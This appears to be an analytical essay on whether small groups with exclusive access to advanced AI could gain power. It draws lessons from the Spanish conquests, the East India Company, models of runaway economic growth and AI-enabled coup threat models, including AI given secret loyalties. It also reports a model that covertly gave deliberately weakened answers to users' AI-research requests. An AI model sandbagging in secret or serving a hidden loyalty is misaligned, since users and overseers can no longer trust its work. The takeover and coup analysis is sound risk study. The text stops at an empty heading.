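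Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a huge region even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the region's resources, knows little about the place and is divided by internal quarrels. Its technology and diplomacy have to be better than its opponents', but not enormously better. He was writing about an AI system acting for itself, and thought it might need nothing more exotic than good software for drones, hacking and propaganda. If he is right, the same should hold for a few people helped by such a system, and it would matter less that governments and large firms have more money and staff.

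### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo wrote the essay from Wikipedia articles, and historians would change parts of it. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, was an independent state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades, as the archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and then joined them.

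That November Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people. In the usual account, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for months, but the historian Matthew Restall doubts that Moctezuma was ever a prisoner. In 1520 the governor of Cuba, whose orders Cortés had defied, sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, his men in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fled by night with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés began a siege with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 ships for the surrounding lake and a vast number of native allies. The city fell on 13 August.

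Francisco Pizarro had only 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother in a civil war and had tens of thousands of soldiers nearby, but he came to the meeting with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. That afternoon, Pizarro's men killed many of the attendants and seized the emperor. They issued orders through him for months before executing him, then took the capital, Cuzco, with local help. But Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. An independent Inca state survived until 1572, forty years after Atahualpa's capture.

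Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, faced enemies who also had cannon, sometimes more than he did. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and with them he captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca, on the sea route to China, in 1511. He failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to rival merchants, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that Albuquerque had completed a plan to control the ocean's trade by 1513. Albuquerque was also a royal governor whose king sent out a new fleet every year, so his conquests are a poor example of a small group acting for itself.

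### Technology, experience and diplomacy

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors needed better technology, but that it can't fully explain their success. He asks the reader to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country far better than he did, yet Kokotajlo doubts they would have taken over Mexico.

*predictions questions about conquistadors* checks predictions about the two American conquests against a long history read afterwards. The prediction was that steel armour mattered most, but the final ranking put horses first, then armour, steel weapons and guns. Cortés's ships on the lake may have mattered more than any of these. According to Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*, Cortés built them with masts and rigging from the ships he had scuttled on the coast, and he could launch them only because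 Texcoco, an Aztec city, had allied with him.

Kokotajlo also credits what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he attributes mostly to experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Pizarro questioned Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. Kokotajlo contrasts the Incas with Japan in 1853, when an American fleet arrived to force the country to open its ports. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government, and the man in charge stayed well away from the visitors. Japan kept its independence despite a large technological gap, though Kokotajlo suspects other causes mattered more. Mexico fits his theory less well than he expected, because the Aztecs had excellent intelligence about Cortés from the moment he reached their territory.

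One reader of the essay quoted a military historian who thinks the technological gap in the Americas was overwhelming. In his view, native armies were thousands of years behind, and a Roman legion would have had many of the Spaniards' advantages. If so, Mexico and Peru are weak evidence about what a moderate advantage can do. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was nearly as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. Both men could be right, because a few horsemen could scatter many more men on foot in an open field, but 500 Spaniards could not have fought an entire empire for weeks without food, rest or replacements.

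Small forces conquered large empires by recruiting as they went. In a talk, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. If every victory attracted as many allies as the force already had, eight victories would turn 500 men into 128,000. Such a force only has to be stronger than its next opponent, provided people expect it to keep winning.

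### Disease

Matthew Barnett, who reviewed the essay for a newsletter on AI alignment, objected that disease had brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Europeans carried smallpox, measles and other infections to which Native Americans had no immunity, and by some estimates these eventually killed 90 to 95 per cent of the population. Barnett argued that an empire in the middle of such an epidemic loses its chain of command as well as its soldiers. He also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases. Europeans did not conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, when quinine protected them from malaria, even though many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas.

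Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Albuquerque. He also thought it could not have changed the odds in the Americas enough. If a conquistador normally faced a society 10,000 times the size of his force and disease cut its strength by 90 per cent, it would still be 1,000 times the size of his force. Barnett thought this reasoning was wrong because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may no longer be able to act together. Kokotajlo also pointed out that if disease kept Europeans out of Africa, their failure there doesn't show that technology and diplomacy would have been too weak.

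In Mexico, the timing of the smallpox epidemic supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, who had already allied with the Tlaxcalans and spent months in the capital. It killed his allies as well as his enemies. The 90 per cent figure also covers many epidemics over about a century, and Barnett himself put Aztec deaths at about 40 per cent. Still, the outbreak killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, as the Aztecs were recovering from the first war and before the second began.

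The timing of events in Peru supports Barnett. An epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving sons then fought over the throne. Without the epidemic, Pizarro might well have met an undisputed emperor and found far fewer Incas willing to help him.

Kokotajlo at first conceded, in an addition to the essay, that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories, and in a 2021 review he wrote that the objection about disease seemed "pretty wrong". However, the history he used to score his predictions was by William Prescott, who wrote in the 1830s and 1840s. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and uses Prescott's name for the heroic version of events that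 historians have spent decades correcting. The evidence supports Kokotajlo's conclusion better with the qualification than without it.

Disease probably helped the Spaniards most after they had won. Kokotajlo suggested in another discussion that it may have helped them betray their allies and take control of the region. As the native population fell and more settlers arrived, the peoples who had fought beside Cortés became less able to expel the Spaniards.

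### The allies who did most of the fighting

Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), he puts the Spanish share of the besieging army at less than 1 per cent. Kirkus Reviews reports his estimate that there were 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard and that the combined force outnumbered the defenders by four or five to one. On those figures, a large army defeated a smaller one at Tenochtitlan. Sixteenth-century headcounts are unreliable, and Kokotajlo's essay gives a range of 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, but he also accepts that about 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native.

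These allies followed Cortés while he seemed to be winning, but he could not make them stay. At the end of June 1521, the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the city's main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home. They returned in July to finish the siege, when the defenders had retreated to one district.

According to Carballo, Tlaxcala and Cortés's other allies were willing to help him because they thought they were replacing one distant overlord with another, or taking its place themselves. A Mesoamerican empire normally taxed the cities it defeated and let them keep their own rulers, religion and economy. Spain wanted direct control, which none of the allies had experienced. Tlaxcala still negotiated partial self-government for the rest of the century.

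The Spaniards did not control Mexico when Tenochtitlan fell. According to Restall, Texcoco and Tlaxcala were then better placed to dominate the region, and campaigns in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years. Native soldiers did much of the fighting in these campaigns too. Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012), an extract from *Seven Myths*, includes a 1560 letter in which the rulers of Huejotzingo reminded the Spanish king that their people had fought for him as far away as Guatemala. In the 1690s, Maya companies with their own officers were still helping the Spaniards conquer other Maya.

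Restall's numbers are compatible with Kokotajlo's account, since Kokotajlo had always treated alliances as a large part of the explanation. The Spaniards joined a rebellion larger than their own force, so it is misleading to say that 500 men defeated an empire of several million. They did end up ruling the people who had won the war for them, but this took several decades, during which epidemics weakened everyone else and ships brought more settlers.

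### European power in Asia and Africa

Europeans did not conquer large parts of Asia in the sixteenth century, which suggests that a moderate advantage was not enough. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (reviewed by Kinkel, 2019) that Europe had no general military superiority before the Industrial Revolution. Its traders in Asia and Africa depended on the goodwill of local rulers. Its large professional armies fought only one non-European power, the Ottoman Empire, and lost to it more often than they won.

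In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that Europeans expanded overseas partly by winning local allies but mostly by deferring to any state strong enough to throw them out. Scholars have often credited the expansion to the massed musketeers, modern fortresses and heavy taxation that European armies relied on at home, but Sharman says the expeditions to other continents had none of these.

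Sharman's argument works better on land than at sea. Portuguese warships could beat almost any other ships in the Indian Ocean, and local merchants had to buy passes from Portugal to sail safely. But Portugal could not govern a province with ships, and its ships lost to the Chinese navy off the coast of China in 1521 and 1522.

Kokotajlo relies on the case of Albuquerque when critics bring up disease. Without the help of an epidemic, about a thousand Europeans captured a string of ports, but they did not topple the empires inland. Kokotajlo replies that Albuquerque still beat much larger forces, and that Malacca was a state whose population and army far outnumbered his men. That is fair, but Malacca was a single coastal city, where ships were most useful.

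### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only cases that suit his argument. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that both fell. After studying those conquests, he predicted that there would be others like them, and found Albuquerque's after about twenty minutes of searching. But he was searching for another success, and a list that includes some failures looks different.

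| Leader and place | Date | European fighters | Local support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico | 1519–21 | about 500, later 1,000 | tens of thousands or more | Capital fell |
| Pizarro, Peru | 1532–33 | 168 at first | little at first, then thousands | Emperor captured, capital taken |
| Magellan, Philippines | 1521 | about 50 | told his allies to watch | Killed on the beach |
| Narváez, Florida | 1528 | about 300 | none that lasted | Four survivors |
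| De Soto, North America | 1539–43 | about 600 | little that lasted | Half died, no colony |

Ferdinand Magellan came closest to testing what a small force could do without local allies. He had allied with the ruler of Cebu and offered to punish a neighbouring chief for him. According to a member of the expedition, Magellan took 49 men ashore against about 1,500 and asked his allies to stay in their boats and watch how Spaniards fought. He had steel and guns and thought little of his enemy, but he was killed within hours.

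When asked about failed expeditions after his talk, Kokotajlo said that perhaps a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He is right that Narváez and de Soto had no great empire to take over, so they are not a clean test of whether a small force could conquer one. But their failures suggest that the Aztec and Inca empires were easier to conquer because they were centralised. Each had a ruler to seize, a capital to occupy and a system of tribute that the Spaniards could keep using. The Maya had no single ruler, and their last kingdom held out until 1697.

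Other ventures failed because of the weather or fellow Europeans. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, sailed from Guatemala to seize the north of the Inca empire in 1534. Many of the native people he had forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and once across he found that another Spaniard had already claimed the area. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela only from 1528 to 1556. Much nearer home, Portugal invaded Morocco in 1578 with more than 15,000 men and lost its king and most of its army in one day.

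### A trading company that governed India

The English East India Company resembles a modern company more closely than Cortés does. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) calls such firms company-states, because they traded for profit but their charters also let them make war, sign treaties and govern. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022), the English company could raise its own troops from 1661 and mint money by 1677.

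For its first 150 years, the East India Company was weak in India. When it went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, it lost and had to pay a fine and ask for pardon. In 1689 its directors were still writing that they needed local revenue to "make us a nation in India". But by the 1750s the Mughal empire was breaking up and provincial rulers were competing for what remained.

One of them, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the company's base at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive recaptured it and met the nawab at Plassey in June 1757 with about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian, against around 50,000. But Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, with the help of the Jagat Seths, the richest bankers in Bengal. Most of the nawab's army stood and watched. Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the company and its officers enormous sums.

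In 1765, after the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Srivastava estimates that it could now tax 10 million people, twice the population of England. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more territory, which brought in more taxes. Indian bankers lent the company money in the meantime. By 1800 its army was larger than England's, and most of its soldiers were always Indian. On the eve of the rebellion of 1857, British India had more than 230,000 Indian soldiers and about 45,000 European ones.

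Barnett objected that the British conquered India with large fleets and far better technology. Kokotajlo answered that the large forces were a result of earlier conquests, and the East India Company's finances support this. A few thousand men and a bribed general were enough to start the conquest. But the company had already spent a century and a half in India before Plassey, learning who owed money to whom and who hated whom.

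The British government took control of the company in stages. Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders and found that, after conquering Bengal, the company began to treat its power as its own right rather than a privilege from the Crown. That alarmed politicians who had previously tolerated it. When the company ran short of money in the early 1770s, they had a chance to intervene. Parliament bailed it out in 1773 in return for closer oversight, which it tightened in 1784. In 1833 the company stopped trading and became purely an administrator.

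The company's dependence on Indian soldiers nearly destroyed it in 1857, when much of its Bengal army mutinied and the revolt spread across northern India. Other Indian troops and British reinforcements put down the revolt. The company had ruled more people than any European king, but it could not stop Parliament from rewriting its charter, and in 1858 the government took over both the administration of India and the company's army. The company ceased to exist in 1874.

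### Help from the stronger side

In nearly all these conquests, the newcomers relied heavily on people from the stronger side. Tlaxcala wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, the losers of the Inca civil war wanted revenge, and Mir Jafar wanted to be nawab. Each thought the newcomers were useful and underestimated how hard it would be to get rid of them afterwards. A company with frontier AI could make similar offers, such as helping a president win an election or a general win a war. It would need enough skill to choose the right partner, but it would not need to be stronger than the whole country.

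That route is much less promising for five people who have bought the same AI as everyone else. Cortés could offer horses, steel and ships that nobody else in Mexico had, and the apparent backing of a powerful king. The surprise that helped him and Pizarro would also be harder to repeat. Atahualpa had never heard of Cortés, whereas governments have watched AI companies closely for years, though they may misjudge what the newest systems can do.

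All of these conquerors relied on large numbers of people. If AI could do the work of the 100,000 or more native soldiers at Tenochtitlan, its owners would not need to win allies who might desert after a setback. The conquests of the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries provide very little evidence about that possibility. The owners would first have to obtain enough machines to replace an army, along with the factories and energy to keep them running.

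## Whether one company could outgrow the rest of the economy

A company with enough machines might gain power without fighting anyone, by growing until everyone else's factories, robots and data centres were small by comparison. Tom Davidson explored this idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay that is mostly about countries but ends with the case of a single company.

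### Growth that speeds up with size

Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. A country with eight times Britain's output would still have eight times as much after both had grown by 2 per cent a year for a century.

Davidson expects this to change if AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, but a fully automated economy could build more robots and chips, which would produce more output, which would pay for more robots and chips. Together with the usual gains from new technology, this could make an economy grow faster as it gets larger. His graphs use this equation:

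Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size and t is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size. If k is 0.01, an economy of size 1 initially grows at 1 per cent a year and an economy of size 2 at 2 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
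| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The smaller economy is always 50 years behind. It reaches size 10 in year 90, while the larger one got there in year 40. The clock-time lead stays the same, but the difference in size becomes enormous. (The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth before physical limits slow it down.)

An ordinary lead becomes overwhelming only if growth gets very fast. Davidson considers a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If it stays 14 years ahead and both economies eventually double every two years, its lead amounts to seven doublings, making its economy 128 times as large as its rival's.

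### Trade, supply chains and copying

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade can draw on their partners' output as well as their own. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading and all other countries kept trading as one bloc with the same AI, the bloc would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading.

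Davidson thinks a lead in AI might let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 70 per cent of the world total. The comparison is loose because Britain took four centuries and never came near half. A group of allies would need a smaller gain, since by Davidson's figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half.

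The leader would also have to manage without foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output by two-thirds. A country with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. But if everyone else's output fell by only half, the leader's share would drop to 50 per cent. Davidson expects a leader to replace its suppliers gradually, which would reduce its losses.

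He finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can buy the product and take it apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed. During the Industrial Revolution, England tried to prevent copying by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and the government repealed the bans by the 1840s.

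Companies in the leading country would have good reasons to help other countries catch up. American AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. An American AI company could earn a great deal by showing German workers how to build robots in their existing factories. Those robots would then be in Germany and could build more. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made both countries richer.

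A bloc that outgrew everyone else might later split. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can then outgrow the other 25. People who expected this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could keep an alliance together, and a government could stop part of its country from breaking away. A company has less of this problem because it already has a single management, which should also make it better at refusing trades that help its rivals.

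Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He is unsure whether it would. If it did, it might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Otherwise, growth would eventually reach the limits of technology and other countries would catch up.

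### Why most economists expect slower growth

Most economists do not expect growth to speed up nearly this much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. The researchers also asked the economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. Even then, their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent, which would double an economy in 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, gives an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for that forecast.

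Some of the economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, or thought that trade wars and an ageing population would offset part of the gain. Several noted that no developed economy had sustained growth of 10 per cent or more.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a more precise reason, which they call weak links. Production needs many different tasks, and plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. A factory with unlimited engines still cannot make more cars than it has wheels for. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones applies the idea to research. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

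Weak links may leave room for a very large gain in output but make it arrive slowly. As a rough calculation, suppose production needs ten equally important tasks, and AI makes nine of them almost free. Under one plausible assumption about how well tasks can replace each other, which Erdil and Besiroglu use as an example, output rises tenfold if the same people go on doing the tenth task, and a hundredfold if everyone who did the other nine moves to it. A hundredfold rise means growth of about 58 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but less than 5 per cent if it takes a century.

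In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast 402 US industries could expand if machines did all the work and all output went into building more capacity. He used government tables that record what those industries buy from each other. Output would double about once a year, even with no other new technology. If half the output went to consumers instead, it would double every 20 months. Reaching these rates would take several years, because factories today make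 few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them.

Binder also has an answer to weak links, the tasks that could hold back production because machines can't yet do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that machines would be able to do the last task too by then.

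His more technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. This explains much of the disagreement. The survey asked about AI that surpasses people at most tasks, but in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is modest when most tasks are automated and explodes only when all of them are. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth above 30 per cent a year before 2100.

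### One company against $400 trillion

Even an economy that doubled every year would grow far too slowly for one company to overtake everyone else in the time it is likely to have. Davidson's scenario begins with a company that automates AI research before its rivals and gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It might extend the monopoly by buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging other projects. It would then control nearly all of the world's best mental work, but it would need factories and robots to do anything physical. (A team that buys AI could not get such a monopoly in the first place.)

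Davidson estimates that the rest of the world's physical capital, such as buildings and machines, is worth about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. No company could buy more than that, so a company trying to outgrow the rest of the economy would need machines that build more machines, and would have to multiply them before a rival developed equally good AI. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of these machines and then has nine months left. The $1 trillion is a generous assumption, since it is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026.

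| Time for the machines to double | Value after nine months | Compared with $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 128% |
| 2 months | about $23 trillion | 6% |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% |
| 6 months | about $2.8 trillion | 0.7% |
| 1 year | about $1.7 trillion | 0.4% |

The result depends most on the doubling time. Starting with $1 trillion, the company needs between eight and nine doublings to pass $400 trillion, so its machines must double about once a month. Starting with $10 trillion would help little, because the machines would still have to double every 1.7 months. A longer monopoly would help more, but if the machines took a year to double, the monopoly would have to last more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything.

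The machines could double more slowly at first if they improved as the company built more of them. If their growth rate doubled after every three doublings, a first doubling time of about 2.4 months would be short enough.

Nothing in today's industry comes close to either speed. In Binder's most extreme case, with free labour and every plant running nonstop, output doubles every six months. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production currently doubles about every three years, and that output cannot rise much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought advanced chips would be the main bottleneck.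 Binder doubted it because chips make up a small share of the capital needed, but said he had not studied the question in detail.

Davidson concluded that a company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world but probably wouldn't, partly because governments would have strong reasons to intervene. He expected machines to take about a year to double in number when AI first matched people at all kinds of work. He later added that he had measured from too early a point, because the company would go through an intelligence explosion first and by the end of it might be able to design machines that copied themselves much faster.

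This made him think the company had a better chance, though he would still bet against it. In the discussion that followed, he thought it would most plausibly succeed with a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital and machines that doubled every month at first and faster later. The acceleration is essential, because with steady monthly doubling $250 billion would grow to only $16 trillion in six months.

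### Kokotajlo's stronger view

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a lead of a few months could be enough to outgrow the rest of the world. He argues that even a country as small as Israel might do it if it were six months ahead in a very fast intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thinks a company might do it too. It could sell drugs, software and films to the rest of the world, spend the money on raw materials and labour, and keep its best industrial technology for itself.

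Kokotajlo was also less worried about copying. He expected it to speed up much less than research, so that a new product would be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere had taken it apart and worked out how to make it. Davidson answered that other countries would also have powerful AI, which would speed up copying. Kokotajlo agreed this would happen if their AI were about as good as the leader's, but he expected a six-month gap to leave it far behind. Davidson's assumption looks safer at the pace of 2026, when rivals' released models are often only weeks apart, but it might fail in an intelligence explosion.

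They also disagreed about how soon the machines would start multiplying. Davidson thought the intelligence explosion might stall years before factories caught up, giving other countries time to get similar AI. Kokotajlo expected the intelligence explosion and the growth in factories to overlap. He put the chance that extremely capable AI could design and build something as radical as self-copying nanotechnology within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Nobody has built such technology, so current growth rates for robots cannot show whether his estimate is right.

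Existing companies might still demand a large share of the gains. Kokotajlo suggested that the leading AI company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the AI company instead. Davidson thought rebuilding what ASML had accumulated over many years would take months even with much better AI. Meanwhile, ASML could refuse to sell on poor terms, wait half a year and make a deal with whichever AI company was in second place.

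## How exclusive AI could become political power, and what limits it

A company that could not outgrow the rest of the economy might still gain power through one country's government. So far, anyone seizing a government has needed many people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he had not done so. Inside, 190 legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

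Winning over some of the soldiers may not be enough either. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, the German government fled, and a civil servant called Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Other civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. Even long-lasting dictators depend on other people in this way, but they would not if AI did those people's work.

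### How access to the best AI could narrow

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try, and they don't list teams that buy AI among them.

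Much of the paper's argument concerns exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Those people would have far better help than anyone else with political strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research. The paper also describes two other dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them personally instead of the law, and someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to find. These dangers matter most once governments and armies have given AI important jobs, whereas exclusive access could be dangerous before then.

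The argument depends on AI far more capable than that of 2025. It would have to surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, and eventually control robots that could replace soldiers. The three researchers calculate that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of such a system, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

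Access to frontier AI could narrow if fewer organisations build it. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. If AI speeds up AI research, the first company to benefit may leave the others behind. A government might also merge the leading projects to keep them secure, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

This has not happened yet. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. The same three companies had the strongest public models in late 2026, and the US government had not merged their projects.

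Access could also narrow inside each company. In 2025 many employees could use a new model months before the public, often with few safeguards. Forethought expects companies to let fewer and fewer staff use the most dangerous abilities, while chief executives demand full access for themselves, perhaps because it makes them more productive. Heads of state could demand it for national security. Once AI does the research that improves AI, a company no longer needs its researchers, so it no longer has to give them access. Its leaders might then be the only people who know how capable the newest model is.

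### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. The partners in this scheme, Project Glasswing, used the model to look for flaws in their own software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

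Critics disliked that a private company was deciding who could use such a model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that one effect was to centralise power. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who pointed out that a private company now had ways to attack "almost every software project you've heard of."

The scheme also spread some power. Sharing Mythos with 200 organisations gave Anthropic less of an advantage than keeping it secret would have, and when a partner repairs a widely used program, everyone who uses that program is safer. But Anthropic chose organisations that were already important, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A five-person company with few customers would have been very unlikely to qualify.

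On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, so in this one field AI was already close to what Forethought's argument assumes.

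Anthropic kept the same arrangement for its November models. On a test of scientific research tasks, the restricted version scored 75.3 per cent and the public version 74.6, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so for most work the public has nearly the same AI as the chosen partners. Forethought worries about much more exclusive access, in which a handful of people have an AI that nobody else can use for anything.

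A leading company can also narrow access by giving its rivals worse help. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic stated in one paragraph of the model's 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would, without telling users, give deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with frontier AI research. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of use. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was free to use its best model for such research while sabotaging anyone else who tried.

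Anthropic apologised the day after the release and made the limits visible but did not remove them. Public pressure brought this change quickly, but critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had published it.

### Whether slow institutions would prevent a takeover

A group with a very capable AI would still have to get a government to run on it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and spreading the products through society. Because people, organisations and laws have to change before a product spreads, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

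Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Armies have similar reasons to be careful. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody could replace an army or a civil service with AI in a few months, so everyone else would have years to object.

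Project Glasswing partly supports them. Anthropic reported that Mythos found flaws faster than people could check, disclose and repair them. An attacker with the same model would not have had to wait for any of those steps. The slowness that makes institutions harder to automate also delays their defence.

Using exclusive AI for advice also requires much less adoption than using it to replace an army. A president or chief executive can ask an AI for political strategy, or for gaps in the constitution, without a procurement process or a training programme. Forethought adds that a war or other emergency could push armies into using AI before they had made it safe. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to the idea that AI could rapidly replace soldiers and officials, but a weak one to the idea that it could secretly advise people who already hold office. Leaders who had only AI advice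 would still depend on human soldiers, as Yoon did.

### Rivals with similar AI

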